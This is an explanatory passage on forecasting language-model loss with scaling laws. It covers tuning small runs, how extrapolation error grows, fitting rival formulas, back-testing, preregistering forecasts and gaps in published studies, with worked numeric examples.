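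Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) later found that models with equal loss have equal abilities across different sizes, architectures and training settings, as long as the training data are the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* similarly reports that its runs with repeated and with paraphrased text fell on a single curve from loss to task performance. These findings are compatible with Lourie's results, because the reversal on CoQA came from comparing different training data. But even if models with equal loss get equal scores, the curve's shape isn't known in advance, so the score at a loss that no model has reached may still be unpredictable.

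Other forecasters have changed what they predict. Marin's forecasts for Delphi first predict the probability a model gives to the right answer, then convert it to accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. This probability improves smoothly even while accuracy stays near chance, as accuracy did on these benchmarks below about 10^21 operations. Hu and colleagues, including Lourie and Cho, replaced fixed formulas with a neural network. Its success on unseen tasks suggests that irregular behaviour has some structure.

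### Which forecasts get published

The published record probably makes forecasts look more accurate than they are. A company that correctly predicts its flagship model's loss will want to report it, but if an expensive training run misses the forecast, the company will usually try to fix the training recipe before publishing anything.

Selective publication can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Suppose 20 teams make forecasts and 8 are accurate. If all 8 publish but only 2 of the other 12 do, readers will see a success rate of 80 per cent when the true rate is 40 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportions. Preregistration helps only if people can also see the forecasts that failed, so a public list of forecasts with no outcome attached would be more useful than another report of a single success.

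Published fits can be unreliable even without a large extrapolation. In a 2025 survey, Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer found many scaling laws hard to reproduce. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues, the survey team also considered laws based on networks of 100 million parameters or less unreliable. Gadre's team succeeded using mostly networks of that size or slightly larger, so such laws don't always fail, but the warning suggests that the team's careful selection of configurations partly explains its success.

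The successes also generalise only so far, because in both cases engineers had worked to keep large runs on the line fitted to small ones. OpenAI set out to build training methods that would behave predictably at every scale, and used the forecast to check whether it had succeeded. Delphi's recipe has explicit rules for adjusting the learning rate as runs get longer. A correct forecast is evidence about the recipe used, including its rules for changing settings with scale. A team with a different optimiser or different data can't assume that its own forecasts will be accurate to within 0.2 per cent.

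A forecast can be correct even if other curves that fit the ladder equally well would have given wrong ones. Delphi's was one of the ladders on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found equally good fits that disagreed widely at 300 times the largest compute. Marin's forecast was accurate at about that distance. Its formula and fitting method may have excluded the bad curves for good reasons, or Marin may have been somewhat lucky, and one result isn't enough to tell which. A second and third accurate forecast from the same unchanged procedure would make luck much less likely.

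GPT-4's loss on code showed no sharp break across a 10,000-fold range of compute. This doesn't favour the manifold account over the skills account or superposition, because all three predict that the same trend would continue.

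## Validating an extrapolation beyond the fitted range

A team planning an expensive run can check its forecast for errors before spending the money. There is no rule for how far a scaling law can safely be extrapolated. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found no consensus on how many factors of ten an extrapolation can span, or on how wide a range of compute the fitted runs should cover. Each forecast therefore needs its own evidence, and a team can gather most of it from runs that cost much less than the target run.

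### Stating the target and what stays fixed

The team should first write down the N and D of the planned run, the text on which it will measure the loss, and every value and rule in the recipe that will stay the same. The recipe may lower the learning rate as networks get wider, for example, if the team chose that rule before the forecast and followed it throughout the ladder.

Forecasters should also state how far the target lies beyond the fitted range. If the largest fitted run has 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, and the target has 30 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, the forecast extends 30-fold in both parameters and tokens, and 900-fold in compute.

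This step fails if the target differs from the ladder in ways that N and D do not capture, such as a new tokeniser or a different mixture of text. A longer context is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues point out that the approximation C ≈ 6ND leaves out compute that grows with context length, so it may not hold for models with contexts of 128,000 tokens or more. A team that has to change the recipe needs either a new ladder or a separate measurement of the change's effect.

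### Varying N and D separately

The ladder should include networks of the same size trained on very different amounts of data, so that the fit can separate the size term from the data term. The amounts should differ enough to pass the coverage test of Kricheli and colleagues.

If the fitted runs cover a narrow range of tokens per parameter, that range can also determine the best ratio the fit predicts. Li and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla form to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and then to runs with at least 22. For budgets above 10^22 operations, the first fit gave a best ratio below 18 and the second one above 22. A best ratio at or beyond the edge of the fitted range is therefore a warning sign, as is a large change in the coefficients A or B when the analyst drops a few runs.

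A single training run can be reused to test several amounts of data, D. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues trained each network once without lowering the learning rate and saved it at eight evenly spaced points. From each point they trained a branch for 25 per cent more steps while lowering the learning rate almost to zero. The main run and its eight branches used about 2.1 times as much compute as the main run alone, whereas eight separate runs of the same lengths would use 5.6 times as much. But the branches share their early training, so their results are not independent.

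### Tuning every rung

Each network size used in the fit needs its own tuning, because a scaling law describes the best loss each size can reach. If small networks fall further short of their best than large ones do, the fitted slope will be wrong.

Lourie and colleagues measured how much tuning this takes. They trained Llama-style models of seven sizes, each about double the last, on educational web pages. They fitted the Chinchilla form to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used those with 67 and 134 million to make decisions about their method, and kept those with 268 million for the final test.

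They varied seven settings that an engineer picks before training, including the batch size and the learning rate (between 0.00001 and 0.1). They tried more than 800 random configurations of these settings at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest. For each size and amount of data, they kept the lowest loss.

They then repeated the fit with fewer configurations per size, and compared every result with the best losses from the whole search:

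| Configurations per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too much noise for a reliable fit |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

With the full search, the law predicted losses at 268 million parameters with a typical error of about 0.0045 bits per character. This is good evidence that scaling laws extend down to very small networks, at least for this architecture and text. However, the prediction covers an eightfold increase in parameters, and a forecast for a frontier model has to extrapolate much further. The runs used for fitting also covered less than a threefold range of tokens per parameter. With β = 0.28, they have only about an eighth of the variance that the coverage test requires, so the accurate forecast does not support any claim about how the loss divides between model size and data.

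Small networks need such a long search because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random draws therefore all fall outside this range 72 per cent of the time for the smaller network and 27 per cent of the time for the larger. Finding a configuration within this range is still not enough, because the range is more than twenty times as wide as the error of the final forecast.

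The number of settings that matter also changes with network size. Near the best configuration, the loss curves upward in only a few directions. Lourie and colleagues call the number of these directions the effective number of settings, and found that it fell to one as networks grew. The expected gap between the best of M random configurations and the true optimum shrinks roughly as 1/M with two effective settings and as 1/M² with one. They calculate that 100 configurations with two effective settings leave the same gap as 14 with one, or about 860 with three, ignoring variation between random seeds.

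One study concludes that tuning matters more than any other ingredient. Tuning determined whether a law was visible at all, but lowering the learning rate at the end of training was also very important for forecast accuracy. It cut the squared error on the test size by 98 per cent, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. Choosing the best configuration separately for each amount of data halved the squared error.

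The search that needed 256 configurations also covered a very wide range. A team that already knows roughly which learning rates work could search a narrower range and need fewer.

Li and colleagues trained networks of 12 million to 1 billion parameters and found that the best learning rate was 0.004 at the smallest size and 0.001 at the largest. Their fitted law changed greatly depending on whether they tuned the rate at each size or used one rate for all.

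Tuning small networks takes little compute. If dataset size D grows in proportion to parameter count N, compute grows as the square of N, and one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes therefore takes about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

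A search has probably stopped too early if its best configuration lies at the edge of the search range, or if doubling the number of configurations still lowers the best loss noticeably. Lourie and colleagues use a more formal check. If the search has found the bottom of the bowl, the number of configurations with a loss within a small gap of the best should grow with that gap as the bowl shape implies. If the number doesn't grow this way, the search has probably missed the optimum.

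### How errors grow with distance

Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation compounds small errors, and they illustrate this with a simple case. The reducible loss is assumed to be a power of compute, so its logarithm falls linearly with log compute. An analyst fits a line by least squares to four runs equally spaced in log compute. The forecast log reducible loss at any other point is then a weighted sum of the four runs' log reducible losses.

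Measured in steps from the centre of the ladder, the runs are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The squares of these distances add up to 5. A target three steps beyond the largest run is 4.5 steps from the centre, and a run at distance d has the weight

1/4 + 4.5 × d/5 = 0.25 + 0.9d

| Run | Distance from centre | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Second | −0.5 | −0.2 |
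| Third | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Largest | 1.5 | 1.6 |

If the four runs have independent errors of the same size, the standard error of the forecast is √(1.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² + 1.6²), or about 2.1, times that of a single run. With tenfold steps, this forecast is three steps beyond the largest run, at 1,000 times its compute. The factor would be 1.2 for one step and 3.4 for six.

The factor of 2.1 applies when the errors in the runs are independent, in which case an error of 1 per cent in each run becomes about 2 per cent in the forecast. Errors from poor tuning are not independent, because poor tuning always raises the loss and raises it most for small networks. Suppose the reducible losses of the four runs are 10, 5, 2 and 0 per cent too high, from smallest to largest. The fitted line is then too steep, and the forecast is about 10 per cent too low, even though the largest run is perfectly tuned.

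An error that affects every run equally is harder to notice, because the points still lie on a straight line and the fit doesn't reveal it. The weights add up to 1, so if every reducible loss is 5 per cent too high, the forecast is also 5 per cent too high.

The weights also help a team decide how to divide its tuning compute among the rungs. For a forecast one step beyond the ladder, they are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Lourie and colleagues derive the best division from these weights, the compute each run takes and the number of settings that matter at each size. If each run takes four times as much compute as a run on the rung below, the top rung should get about 0.8 times as many runs as its neighbour but 3.2 times as much compute. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tried this plan.

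For that one-step forecast, the second run has a weight of zero, so the calculation would allocate nothing to it. This is efficient only if the team already knows that the line is straight. Testing whether it bends requires runs in the middle as well as at the ends.

The standard error assumes that the formula is right and that the analyst knows the floor, E, so it is a lower bound on the uncertainty. In practice, the analyst must also estimate the floor from the runs. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate samples of runs from their four smallest sizes, the curves agreed well near the data but diverged beyond it because the estimates of the floor varied widely. The team advises against choosing between two models by extending both curves far enough to compare their floors.

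### Fitting rival formulas and reporting the range

In an invented ladder with tenfold steps in compute, four runs have losses of 2.80, 2.60, 2.44 and 2.312 nats. They exactly follow a floor of 1.80 plus a reducible loss that shrinks by 20 per cent per step. An analyst who does not know this can fix the floor at several values and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the remaining loss each time:

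| Assumed floor | Largest miss on the four runs | Forecast three steps beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 0.003 | 2.04 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 2.06 |
| 1.90 | 0.004 | 2.09 |
| 2.00 | 0.011 | 2.12 |

If tuning and random seeds together introduce errors of about 0.005 nats, any floor from 1.70 to 1.90 is consistent with the runs. An honest forecast would then be a range, from 2.04 to 2.09, whose width is about a fifth of the improvement the team hopes to gain from the larger run.

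Mlodozeniec and Frei advise against relying on a single fit. A team should instead take each formula that survives a penalty for extra constants and find the highest and lowest forecasts among all its fits that are indistinguishable given the noise in the runs. It should then report the widest range. If that range includes results that would lead the team to different decisions, the ladder of runs is too weak for its purpose.

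The choice of formula can reverse a comparison between two designs, as Lourie and colleagues found with two versions of the transformer. Normalisation layers, which rescale the values inside a network, came before each processing step in one version (pre-norm) and after it in the other (post-norm). They fitted laws to both versions at 4 and 34 million parameters and tested them at 134 million. With a separate floor for each version, the curves implied that post-norm would eventually outperform pre-norm, at sizes beyond any they had trained, but with a shared floor pre-norm stayed ahead.

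Both ways of fitting predicted the held-out size about equally well, so the test did not show which was better. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm because it did better near the data and was easier to tune at every size. That is a sensible choice for someone who has to build a model now, but it does not establish which version would perform better at a very large scale.

Calculating a few of a fitted formula's implications takes minutes and can reveal faults that the residuals do not show. When Li and colleagues fitted Kaplan's formula to several sets of runs, it consistently implied that the best number of training tokens was 1, even when they varied many details of the fitting procedure. They suspect that Kaplan and colleagues described their method in too little detail for others to reproduce the fit properly.

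### Predicting runs that already exist

The next step is to back-test each formula by fitting it to the smaller runs in the ladder and predicting the largest ones. Repeating this with several cut-offs shows how quickly the error grows as the forecast extends further beyond the fitted runs. A ladder that spans three factors of ten in compute can test a forecast over one or two factors of ten. If the target is three factors of ten beyond the largest run, the team should expect a larger error there than in any back-test.

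When Li and colleagues removed all their models above about 100 million parameters and refitted the law, the best ratio of data to parameters shifted substantially. If a formula captures how loss depends on scale, its fitted constants should stay roughly the same whichever model sizes the analyst uses. If E rises each time the analyst adds a larger run, it will probably rise again at the target scale. Forecasts that always err in the same direction are also a warning, even when each error is small.

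A back-test loses some of its value each time the analyst uses it to make a choice. If the analyst compares twenty formulas on the same held-out runs, the lowest error will tend to underestimate that formula's error on new runs. To avoid this, Lourie and colleagues made their decisions on the 67- and 134-million-parameter models and kept the 268-million-parameter size for the final test. A team with few large runs may have no clean test except the target run, so it matters more that the team commits to a forecast beforehand.

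### Registering a forecast that could fail

A registered forecast should contain enough detail to settle a later argument. It should include the formula, the fitted constants, the planned N and D, the evaluation text, how much tuning the large run will receive, and an interval for the loss. It should also specify the result that would make the team abandon the formula, and a loss well below the interval counts as a miss too.

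Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* The weak claim is that loss on held-out data falls as a power of compute. They consider this easy to falsify, because measured losses can be checked against such a curve. For example, the claim would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew. The strong claim is that new cognitive abilities emerge unpredictably as loss falls. They consider this unfalsifiable in its current form, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

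Whether the weak claim holds up depends on how precisely it is stated. The reported range for the exponent is about 0.1 to 0.35. After a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.1 leaves half of the reducible loss, while 0.35 leaves 9 per cent. Many results would fit a claim that broad.

Whether a flattening loss counts against a fitted formula depends on the formula. A pure power law falls towards zero, so a loss that levelled off would refute it. Most current formulas include a floor, so their curves level off too. Flattening counts against these formulas only if the loss levels off sooner, or at a higher value, than they allow.

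In the invented ladder, suppose the analyst assumes a floor of 1.80, forecasts 2.06 and then measures 2.09. With the floor raised to 1.90, the curve matches the new result and stays within 0.005 nats of every earlier run. The original forecast was wrong, but a power law with a floor still fits the data. If the analyst measures 2.20 instead, matching it requires a floor of about 2.17, and the new curve misses the smallest run by nearly 0.04 nats, about eight times the measurement error. The ladder and the new run together would then rule out a power law with any constant floor.

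The analyst could still match 2.20 exactly by adding a break at the top of the ladder. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are therefore right about a particular formula with a limited number of constants, but too hasty about the broader claim that loss follows some scaling law. No single result can rule out that claim if people can choose the formula afterwards.

Registering the forecast removes that freedom. In the example, the team could write that the loss will end between 2.04 and 2.09 nats, and that a result above 2.12 would refute a power law with a constant floor for this recipe. It would also have to agree not to blame a miss on tuning. The team may still add a break to the curve afterwards, but this would be a new hypothesis that needs a new forecast.

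The predicted interval should be narrow enough to exclude a rival formula's prediction. If the interval includes 2.08 and a rival formula predicts 2.08, a result of 2.08 gives the team no reason to prefer its own formula. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend testing abilities by registering predictions in advance on several different measures.

### Running intermediate scales and inspecting residuals

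Before training the target, the team should also register a forecast for at least one network between the ladder and the target, and then train that network. In the example with four equally spaced runs, the standard error of the target forecast is 2.1 times the error of one run. Adding a run one step above the ladder reduces this to 1.3 times, and adding one two steps above instead reduces it to 1.1 times. If each step is a tenfold increase in compute, these runs use 1 per cent and 10 per cent of the target's compute.

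More importantly, an intermediate run can show that the formula is wrong, which a standard error cannot do. If the run misses its interval, the team should look for the cause before continuing, rather than simply refitting the curve with the new run included. The cause may be an ordinary fault, such as a learning rate that no longer suits wider networks. If the team finds no such fault, it has learned that the formula fails before using most of its budget.

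Once the intermediate runs are finished, the analyst should check the residuals again by plotting them against compute, N, D and the ratio D/N, since a trend may be visible along one of these axes and hidden along the others. In a sound fit, the residuals scatter around zero without a pattern. In the invented ladder, an assumed floor of 1.70 puts the measured losses above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, while a floor of 1.90 produces the opposite pattern. The misses are at most 0.004 nats in either case, small enough to overlook, but their pattern shows that the line should curve.

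Four runs are too few to establish a trend in the residuals, because a straight line fitted to four noisy points often leaves one by chance. If the residuals of independent runs were equally likely to be positive or negative, three in a row would share a sign one time in four, and eight in a row less than one time in a hundred. The largest runs matter most for a forecast, and a long series of positive residuals among them means the loss is falling more slowly than the formula predicts. The absence of a trend is weaker evidence that the formula will hold, as the failure of Kaplan's rule for dividing compute showed.

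### Extra evidence for causes and mechanisms

A successful forecast of a held-out run is evidence only about the training recipe used for that run. To show that a different dataset, optimiser or architecture would lower the loss, a team has to change that input at several sizes and retune the network after each change. Without retuning, the comparison partly measures which version suits the old settings. Lourie and colleagues met this standard in their experiment on normalisation layers, over the sizes they covered. They retrained the same configurations with post-norm and added hundreds more because post-norm was harder to tune.

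Comparing the losses of matched runs is safer than comparing the fitted constants. Kricheli and colleagues describe a recent attempt by Volkova and colleagues to fit the Chinchilla form separately for each optimiser. In those fits, A was strongly correlated with α, and B with β, so a difference in one constant between two optimisers may only reflect where each fit stopped. The ratios in that ladder of runs, from 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, also failed the coverage test.

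Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model with the data held fixed, because models that learn from different text can have equal loss but different abilities. A team comparing datasets can still measure how each one affects loss on a common evaluation text, but it needs separate tests for the abilities it cares about.

Testing a claim about mechanism requires a measurement that does not use the loss curve, such as how quickly correlations in text weaken with distance. A held-out run cannot replace that measurement, because several mechanisms may predict the same loss for that run.

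### What published studies leave out

Readers of a published scaling law often can't check whether its creators took these steps. Li and colleagues counted what the 51 papers in their survey reported:

| Item reported | Papers, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| The training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How they evaluated the models | 29 |
| How they fitted the curve | 28 |
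| Code for the analysis | 19 |
| Measured scores or saved models | 17 |

Fifteen of the 51 papers did not explain how they counted parameters or training compute, although the counting method can change the result. Among the papers that reported the number of data points in each fit, most used fewer than 50, and some used as few as 4. Only 13 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

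Most of the papers also reported no meaningful validation of the law. Those that validated it mainly compared its predictions with the results of models a few orders of magnitude larger, and a few gave confidence intervals or measures of fit. Some teams may have done checks they didn't report, but a reader with neither the code nor the losses cannot refit the curve, search for other good fits or inspect the residuals.

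Li and colleagues propose a checklist that covers the formula, the training runs, the collection of losses and the fitting method, but they write that no known set of actions guarantees a good fit. The most useful item to request when judging a forecast is the table of N, D and final loss for every run, including excluded runs. Anyone with that table can repeat most of the statistical checks on an ordinary computer, though not the tuning.

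### Changes that leave no trace in small runs

A team could follow the procedure perfectly and still make a wrong prediction, because a sharp break in the curve beyond its largest run may have no measurable effect on the runs it has done. In that case, better tuning, more small runs and a complete search for near-optimal fits would not reveal the break.

The team can observe some late changes in small networks first if it knows what might cause them. If the target run will have to repeat text, the team can measure the effect of repetition on small networks. If it plans to train the large network with less precise arithmetic, it can train small networks that way first. Such tests help only if the effect depends on a condition that the team can reproduce at a small scale, so they would miss an instability that appears only in very large networks.

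Only training at a larger scale provides direct evidence against causes that nobody has thought of. Each intermediate run that matches the prediction raises the smallest scale at which an unseen change could begin. Testing a formula up to a tenth of the target's compute, rather than a thousandth, shrinks the untested range from three factors of ten to one, though a surprise could still occur in that range.
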